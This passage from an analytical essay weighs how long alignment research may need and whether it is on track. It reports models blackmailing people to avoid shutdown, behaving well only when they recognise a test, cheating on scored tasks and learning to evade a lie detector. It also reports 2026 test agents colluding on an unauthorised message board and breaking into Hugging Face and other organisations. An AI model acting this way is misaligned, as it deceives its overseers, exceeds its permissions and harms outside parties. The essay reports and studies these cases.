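All four are upper limits on the delay. None depends on how hard alignment is, so the plan would be much the same if alignment needed 60 years. Alexander, who speaks only for himself, admits that the scenario's jump to superintelligence soon after 2040 is there for "narrative flow". By then, people would have given trustworthy AI systems control over things like nuclear weapons, which would remove most of the danger of waiting. If those systems said they needed until 2100 to be sure about superintelligence, he would let them have it.

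At the start of the ten years, in the early 2030s, companies still build more capable systems, under a limit on their capability that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at systems about as capable as the greatest human geniuses, keep them in guarded data centres and put them to work on alignment. Alexander says this stage should take around ten years, but the scenario's dates leave only about five.

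He expects it to supply tens of billions of researcher-years, millions of times the total so far. The plan's main assumption is therefore that a lack of labour is holding alignment back. If Soares is right that some pieces take one person 25 years, the AI researchers would also have to think at least five times as fast as people to finish them in five years. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, mention other uses for the time, including distributing AI's benefits and preventing a few people from gaining unprecedented power.

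Alexander would hand over control only once people are very certain that the systems are fully aligned, a standard that is hard to turn into a percentage. Greenblatt's 7 per cent for a plan of similar length is the closest available figure. The project has also prepared for having much less time. Its alignment roadmap, a rough draft summarised in *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, sets out what a responsible company should do in a Plan C situation.

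### Why three hundred years might not be enough

Yudkowsky and Soares think the number of years is the wrong thing to focus on. In *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say humanity could probably align artificial superintelligence (ASI) without much trouble with a hundred years and unlimited retries. They think it would very likely settle on a wrong answer if it had three hundred years but no retries.

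Yudkowsky and Soares give an example from astronomy. By the year 500, scholars agreed that the Sun goes round the Earth, and most rejected the alternative. (They call the alternative Copernicus's theory, but he lived a thousand years later. Aristarchus of Samos had proposed the idea in the third century BC.) The mistake lasted until Galileo saw moons circling Jupiter through his telescope. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that scientists often hold a wrong theory confidently until the evidence against it becomes impossible to ignore. In alignment, that evidence would be a superintelligence that kills everyone, so nobody would be left to correct the theory.

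If any theory that researchers agree on has a 20 per cent chance of being right, their chance of success is 20 per cent with one attempt and 89 per cent with ten. Extra years without attempts help only if they make the first theory more likely to be right, and more than a thousand years of agreement about the Sun didn't do that.

The history also offers some hope, because astronomers corrected their mistakes without needing a disaster. Johannes Kepler worked out the shape of the planets' orbits from Tycho Brahe's careful naked-eye measurements, and Galileo needed only a better instrument. Interpretability might help alignment researchers correct their mistakes in the same way. But Kepler and Galileo were studying the actual planets, while alignment researchers can so far examine only systems much weaker than the ones they worry about.

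The main reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that these weaker systems let developers try again after a failure. Amodei calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. People survived the break-ins of 2026 and learned from them. Under Anthropic's proposal for repeated audits and retraining, developers who keep failing in the same way would change their plans and try to explain why alignment looks intractable. Even a failure to align the model would then produce useful evidence.

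This reply works if successive generations of models fail in similar ways, which is more likely when each generation is only slightly more capable than the last. A ten-year slowdown with twenty small steps would then give researchers far more retries than a ten-year ban followed by one large step. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that some step must still be the first to produce a system able to defeat its makers, and that success on earlier steps may not carry over to it.

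They want an international ban with no fixed end. According to Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, they still seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, and suggest preparing for it with a team of genetically engineered geniuses. This fits their argument that people can't learn from their mistakes here and so have to be right the first time, which much cleverer people might manage. If the engineering happens before birth, the plan implies a minimum delay of about 25 years, when the first of these researchers would be ready for work.

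### Bostrom's model of the best delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom starts from the deaths that would occur during a delay. About 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might be able to cure nearly everything they die of. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, where the patient might wait for a better surgeon but could die in the meantime.

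His basic model has three parts: the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, the share of that risk that safety research removes each year, and the rate at which people die while they wait. If the risk starts at *p* and research removes a fixed share *g* of what is left each year, then:

risk after *t* years = *p* · (1 − *g*)^*t*

If the risk starts at 50 per cent and progress removes 5 per cent of the remaining risk each year, the risk is 47.5 per cent after one year, 39 per cent after five, 32 per cent after nine and 18 per cent after twenty. The yearly reduction shrinks because there is less risk left to remove.

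Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, so about 2.5 per cent of them die each year. He assumes that after a successful launch they would live another 1,400 years on average, the life expectancy if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old.

Suppose the risk is still 50 per cent. Waiting one more year lowers it by 2.5 percentage points. But 2.5 per cent of people die of other causes during the year, and half of them would have survived a launch today, so waiting costs 1.25 points. People should therefore wait. When the risk has fallen to 32 per cent, another year removes only 1.6 points and costs 1.7, so they should launch. Bostrom's formula for the best date can be rearranged to give this stopping point directly:

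risk at which to launch = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is the death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the death rate afterwards (1/1,400), and *r* is −ln(1 − *g*), the continuous version of the yearly progress. For progress of 5 per cent a year, the formula gives 32 per cent, which the risk reaches after 8.8 years. For a starting risk of 50 per cent, the results are:

| Share of risk removed each year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
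|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |
| 99% | 12 months | 0.5% |

Delays are longest when progress is moderate, and short when it is very slow or very fast. At 1 per cent a year, waiting a year removes half a point of risk, less than the 1.25 points lost by waiting, so there is no reason to wait even though the danger is enormous. At 90 per cent a year, almost all the risk is gone within two years, so waiting longer achieves little. A short delay in this model can therefore mean either that alignment is nearly solved or that research is achieving almost nothing.

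If the risk starts at 45 per cent and falls by 17 per cent a year, as in Greenblatt's figures, the best delay under the model is a little over seven years, with a risk of about 12 per cent at launch. This delay is fairly close to the ten years in his Plan A.

Such high risks can be acceptable in the model because a successful launch would lengthen life so much. If the only choices are to launch now or never, launching gives a longer life expectancy whenever the risk is below 97 per cent. If people could expect only 60 more years after a successful launch, that limit would fall to 33 per cent. In the example with 5 per cent progress a year, the same change would lengthen the best delay from about nine years to 30. Caring less about the distant future can also lengthen the delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if people value each year of life 3 per cent less than the year before,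 the best delay for a 50 per cent risk and 1 per cent progress rises from zero to 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best delay returns to zero.

### Why Bostrom puts the pause after AGI

Safety research probably won't progress at a constant rate, so Bostrom also built a version in which the rate changes. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its predecessors. Once it exists, they can test the real system in closed conditions and use it to help with the research, so he expects a burst of progress. The easiest improvements then run out. In one scenario, the rates are:

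| Period | Length | Share of risk removed each year |
|---|---|---|
| Before AGI | 5 years | 5% |
| Just after AGI | about 4 months | 70% |
| Next | 1 year | 25% |
| Next | 5 years | 5% |
| After that | no limit | 2% |

If the risk starts at 50 per cent, it falls to 39 per cent over the five years before AGI and to 20 per cent over the next 1.3 years. Another year would lower it by only one more percentage point, so the best pause lasts 1.3 years.

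Bostrom would even give up the years before AGI. In his model, it would be better to reach AGI immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for the same 1.3 years, which would mean launching five years sooner at a risk of 26 per cent. He summarises the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Amodei proposes nearly the opposite, with the extra time coming before models reach critical capability, but both think time is most useful when researchers have capable models to study.

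In another version, researchers don't know the risk but can test for it. They launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it fails. In the scenario above, with the starting risk unknown, testing raises the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 per cent. In another scenario, testing shortens the pause by about two years. Testing is a better way to decide when to launch than fixing a date in advance, as long as a misaligned system can't pass the tests on purpose.

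### People who don't exist yet

Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. He had planned a second analysis that included future generations, but set it aside. He says other important factors would affect the best date overall. If extinction also matters because it prevents all future lives, ordinary deaths during a few decades of delay matter much less by comparison. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, on that view, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

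Suppose the only aim is for humanity to survive, and that other dangers have a 0.1 per cent chance of ending it each year (an invented figure). With a starting risk of 50 per cent and progress of 5 per cent a year, his formula then gives a best delay of 64 years instead of nine, and a risk at launch of 2 per cent instead of 32.

People alive today would also disagree about how long to wait. With the same starting risk and rate of progress, someone with ten years left to live should want to launch immediately, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait about 15 years. Bostrom thinks giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, since the old, sick and poor have less to lose. He grants that many old people would accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, but expects younger people's concern for their parents to roughly cancel this out.

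### When progress might speed up

The basic model assumes a constant rate of progress, which can also lead to bad advice. Suppose the risk of a launch today is 95 per cent and research is achieving nothing. Under the basic model, the best choice is to launch at once, because a 5 per cent chance of 1,400 years is worth 70 years, more than the 40 that people already have.

Now suppose that nothing improves for 25 years, but a new generation of researchers then removes 30 per cent of the risk each year. The best plan is to wait about 33 years and launch when the risk has fallen to 6 per cent. More than half of today's population would die before then, but the average life expectancy would still be about 600 years. So a delay of decades can be best even for people who care only about those alive now, if they have good reason to expect progress to speed up.

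Bostrom's later version lets the rate of progress change, but his numbers for each period are guesses. He puts the burst of progress just after AGI, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares would put it after people have become much smarter. That choice determines whether the delay is a pause of 16 months or a halt of several decades.

His version also counts the danger from AI only at launch. It assumes that developers can build AGI and study it for over a year without losing control of it. If a misaligned system could escape or sabotage the research during that time, much of the risk would come before the pause had helped, and it would be safer to stop before anyone built the system.

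## Whether alignment research is on track

Slowing AI down helps only if researchers would otherwise finish too late. Whether alignment research is on track therefore depends on how likely people are to finish the necessary work before somebody builds the systems that need it. Both dates are very uncertain.

### Two uncertain dates

Suppose alignment needs another 3, 10 or 30 years, and dangerous AI arrives in 2, 5 or 15. If each number is equally likely and the two dates are independent, there are nine equally likely cases:

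| | AI in 2 years | AI in 5 years | AI in 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment takes 3 years | late | in time | in time |
| Alignment takes 10 years | late | late | in time |
| Alignment takes 30 years | late | late | late |

Alignment is solved in time in three of the nine cases. Someone comparing only the middle numbers, ten years for alignment and five for AI, would conclude that alignment was certain to be late.

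If governments delay dangerous AI by five years, it arrives in 7, 10 or 20 years. Alignment is then solved in time in five of the nine cases, counting the one in which both take exactly ten years. In three of those five, it would have been solved in time without the delay, so the delay changes the outcome in only two cases.

In practice the dates aren't independent, because progress in AI can bring both of them closer. Suppose they move together, so that alignment takes 3 years if AI arrives in 2, 10 years if it arrives in 5, and 30 years if it arrives in 15. Alignment is then late in all three cases. Delaying AI by five years would let alignment arrive in time in two of them, which is three times as often as when the dates were independent. This assumes that the delay doesn't also slow alignment research, which it might if researchers have to wait for better AI tools.

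A late arrival could also help in ways besides giving researchers more years. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that AI will probably improve more gradually if it arrives late, partly because developers are likely to automate software research before chip design and chip production, which speed up AI more slowly. Gradual progress would give institutions more warning, and researchers could use human-level AI for longer before stronger AI existed. But today's kind of AI may be unusually safe, because it learns a lot about human values from human writing. If superintelligence comes from a different kind of training in 20 years, some of the alignment work done by then may not apply to it.

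### When dangerous AI might arrive

The earliest dates are for automated AI research. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though a company's target isn't a neutral forecast. In *The Problem*, MIRI's researchers don't rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two of writing, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.

The median expert on a Forecasting Research Institute panel put AGI much later, at 2050, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The panel used a demanding definition of AGI: AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 per cent likely. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40 per cent.

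AI could become dangerous well before it meets that definition. According to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that AI doesn't need to match every human ability to be very dangerous and "just needs to surpass enough of them". For example, a system might be excellent at hacking and AI research long before it could outdo the best accountants. Someone can therefore accept the 2050 forecast and still think that researchers have only a few years to solve alignment.

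### Measuring progress

Nobody can observe either date in advance, so researchers look for signs of progress they can measure today. These signs are useful only if improvement on current systems makes success on stronger ones more likely.

The most common measure is how often models misbehave in developers' tests. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) calls automated auditing the best measure so far, though a very imperfect one. One AI system places the model in a tempting situation, such as working as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to make it misbehave. Another judges the result. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the Claude models released that May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. OpenAI's and Google's models improved around the same time.

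These scores are informative as long as the judge can recognise misbehaviour. Once people can no longer understand what a model is doing, Leike expects the work to feel like improving a score on a test they can't look at and don't fully trust.

The rate of misbehaviour may also fall too slowly to offset the growing use of AI. If a model makes serious mistakes in 1 per cent of its tasks and does 1,000 tasks a day, it makes ten serious mistakes a day. A successor with a tenth of the error rate and a hundred times as many tasks makes 100 a day. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, makes a similar argument in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026). He thinks more capable models have been better aligned, but not by enough to keep up with the rising stakes.

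Interpretability might stay useful for longer than behavioural tests. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger argues that a more capable model can get better at pretending to be aligned, but won't obviously get better at doing so without thinking about the pretence. Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, cites an encouraging experiment by Cundy and Gleave. They built a simple detector that reads a model's internal activity to recognise lies, then trained the model to avoid setting it off. The share of lies fell from 25 to 5 per cent, even though they never updated the detector during training, which gave the model plenty of opportunity to learn how to fool it.

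The experiment is encouraging for stronger models only if their internal activity when lying resembles what the experiment found. It also worked in a setting where researchers could tell which answers were lies. The number of serious problems that interpretability misses would be a more useful general measure of progress, but researchers can determine it only if they already know what the problems are.

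Audits with planted flaws meet this condition. Researchers train a flaw into a model and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), three of four teams succeeded. But all four were looking for the same flaw in the same model, and a flaw that people know how to plant may be easier to find than one that a capable model has reason to hide. Hubinger wants researchers to build harder cases, including models whose flaws only interpretability can detect and models trained on long tasks that reward gaining power. If auditors kept succeeding as the models got better at hiding their flaws, that would be stronger evidence about future systems than a falling rate of misbehaviour.

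Developers could also measure how quickly they fix a failure after identifying it. Several leading models from early 2025 would blackmail people in tests to avoid being shut down. By September, Anthropic had reduced this behaviour in its own models to almost nothing with fairly simple additions to their training. Dishonesty and cheating on scored tasks were also obvious in early 2025, but Barak still listed both as unsolved in March 2026. An average repair time that included only the blackmail would be far too optimistic, because it would leave out the failures that haven't been fixed. It would also leave out any failures in stronger systems that nobody notices.

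Leike reports that his colleagues spent much of 2025 on supervising difficult tasks that have no clear right answer, and made little progress. They don't know why, but their best guess is that the particular tasks they could score don't benefit from extra reasoning. This work is closer to the problem of supervising superintelligence than blackmail tests are, so I give its lack of progress more weight than the improvement in audit scores.

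### Models that recognise tests

A model that can recognise a test can make its developers think it has improved. Suppose a model would misbehave in 10 per cent of tempting situations in real use, but always behaves well when it recognises a test. The rate its developers measure is:

measured rate = real rate × (1 − share of tests recognised)

Suppose a model misbehaves 10 per cent of the time in real use but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90 per cent of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 1 per cent. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises 99 per cent of tests, the measured rate is 0.1 per cent. The successor behaves just as badly in real use, even though its measured rate is ten times lower.

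Leike thinks this effect was small compared with the progress Anthropic made in 2025. While developing Opus 4.5, the company removed a set of training data that had made the model much more aware of tests. The finished model recognised tests less often and misbehaved less. If the model had scored well mainly because it recognised tests, its scores should have got worse. This is good evidence for one model, and Leike says he can't speak for other companies' models.

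Developers can make tests harder to recognise by basing them on records of real work, such as their own researchers' use of a model. Hubinger expects even this to stop working eventually, because a capable model may notice that the records come from the past.

Barak thinks the best news in AI safety may be that models haven't shown much scheming or collusion, because this lets developers use some models to monitor others. But he thinks that if models did start to scheme, their awareness of their situation would make it hard even to measure their alignment.

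### Researchers who became more optimistic

Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. He thinks existing methods will probably be enough. In his experience, models have mostly become better at doing what developers intend as companies have trained them harder on scored tasks, though many people expected that training to produce hidden goals.

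He also thinks some famous examples of misbehaviour look worse than they are. In one test, a model trading shares used inside information and concealed it, but its colleagues had put it under pressure and seemed to want the trade. The model almost never did this when its instructions strongly discouraged such behaviour.

The usual objection is that current models are too weak to take over, so their good behaviour proves little. Garriga-Alonso replies that they are also too weak to hide takeover plans in their written reasoning, where nobody has found any, and asks why models would suddenly start making them.

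Hubinger's explanation is that training selects among the characters a model is able to play. A weak model can imitate a fictional robot well but a real superintelligence only poorly. As models become more capable, training could start to favour characters that earlier models couldn't play well, including misaligned ones that are good at hiding it. This mechanism is plausible, but so far it is supported mostly by argument. Hubinger has become more optimistic on one point, lowering his estimate of the chance that training on text alone produces catastrophic misalignment from 5–10 per cent to 1–5 per cent.

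David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, changed his mind more than that. In January 2026 he lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even if alignment research makes no further progress. He finds current models more aligned than he expected, which makes him more hopeful about using trusted models to supervise stronger ones. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, he recalls that 14 years earlier he hadn't worried about AI because he thought minds were naturally drawn towards certain values. He later retracted that view, but is now tempted to return to it.

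The low end of Dalrymple's new range is still a one in 20 chance of extinction. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI at Berkeley, thinks safe AI is possible, but he says companies would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to bring the risk down to the level people accept from nuclear reactors. By that standard, alignment would be far behind even if Dalrymple were right.

In January, six months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Leike wrote that he was more optimistic about alignment than he had ever been. He thought people needed to reach only a modest target, building an automated alignment researcher they could trust, and that this was in sight. He still called supervising superhuman systems an unsolved problem, and warned that self-improving AI might leave little time to solve it.

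### Researchers who think the hard part is still ahead

Barak disagrees with people who think current alignment is good enough to leave the rest to automated researchers. He expects the remaining work to take many rounds of experiments, and companies will keep giving AI riskier jobs in the meantime. In *Import AI 461*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) considers today's failures broadly manageable because companies have learned to watch for them, but he wants better methods before AI systems start building large parts of their successors.

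Resolution launched in June under the heading "Alignment is not on track", although its announcement says only that it is unclear whether alignment is on track. Its founders complain that companies mostly react to problems after they appear, using methods that work but whose failures are hard to predict. Before anyone trains a superintelligence, they want reasons to expect that good behaviour in tests will continue in situations nobody controls. They aren't confident that automated research will provide those reasons in time.

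*How hard a problem is alignment* estimates that alignment is about 10 to 20 per cent done and probably won't be solved in time. If progress has been proportional to labour, solving alignment would take about as much labour in total as the post estimates for steam engine safety, and the growing field would reach that total in roughly 7 to 11 years. That would be early enough for AGI in 2050 but too late for superintelligence in the early 2030s. But the percentage is a guess, and the last tenth of the work could take much longer than the first.

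MIRI is the most pessimistic. In 2024 it already had almost no hope that the field would finish in time (MIRI 2024), and MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) repeats its call for a global halt. Its researchers expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade. They expect only one attempt, so better behaviour from current models does little to reassure them. In the example with nine cases, they would give most of the probability to the bottom row.

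By September, some senior people at the leading companies were saying similar things about superintelligence. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. In *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?*, Singh quotes Pachocki as saying that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring "to a sufficient degree".

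Part of the disagreement is about which goal to measure progress against. Leike and Hubinger both work at Anthropic, think current models are fairly well aligned, and agree that nobody has solved how to supervise superhuman systems. But Leike was mainly judging how far the field is from a trustworthy automated researcher, while Hubinger's September remark was about superintelligence. The field could be on track to build that researcher and still be far behind on aligning superintelligence. How worrying that is depends on whether the automated researchers would have enough time to solve the remaining problems.

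### The 2026 attacks

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the test was scored.

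Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that its staff had set up incorrectly, some as early as April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that a malicious software package written by one of the models ran on 15 systems. Meta also acknowledged a hack by its AI tools.

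Companies could have prevented much of this with ordinary security methods they already had, such as isolating a test from the internet and checking the setup beforehand. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic attributed its incidents to "misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) relays a complaint about this explanation from Nathan Calvin, who notes that the company later walked the letter back.

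A faulty setup explains how the models could reach real organisations, but not why they attacked them. One innocent explanation is that an agent told to practise hacking may assume everything it can reach is part of the exercise. It would then be mistaking reality for a test, the opposite of the problem with models that recognise tests. This explanation fits OpenAI's case less well, since its agents also used an unauthorised message board and sought information about their own scoring. They weren't reliably doing what their developers intended, so by the definition used here this was a failure of alignment as well as security.

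Researchers had warned about this kind of failure. In March, Barak had said that alignment needed to cover systems with vast numbers of agents, and that models still cheated to get better scores. But nobody had a training method that reliably stopped the cheating. I therefore think the break-ins came mainly from poor use of known precautions, and the agents' willingness to attack came mainly from unfinished alignment research. OpenAI's problems in September support this, since a configuration error let another agent out and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved.

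The attacks give both sides some support. The agents were chasing a score, and METR's account contains no sign of a long-held secret plan for power, which fits Garriga-Alonso's view. But the attacks seem to weaken his claim that harder training mostly makes models better at following developers' intentions, as well as the idea that companies can simply watch for failures and fix them. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI didn't find out that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

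Being on track therefore requires researchers to finish alignment methods and developers to use them properly. In the example with nine cases, alignment had a 33 per cent chance of being ready in time. If there were also a 30 per cent chance that a company in a hurry would misapply a finished method, the chance of success would fall to 23 per cent. With the five-year delay, it would fall from 56 per cent to 39 per cent.
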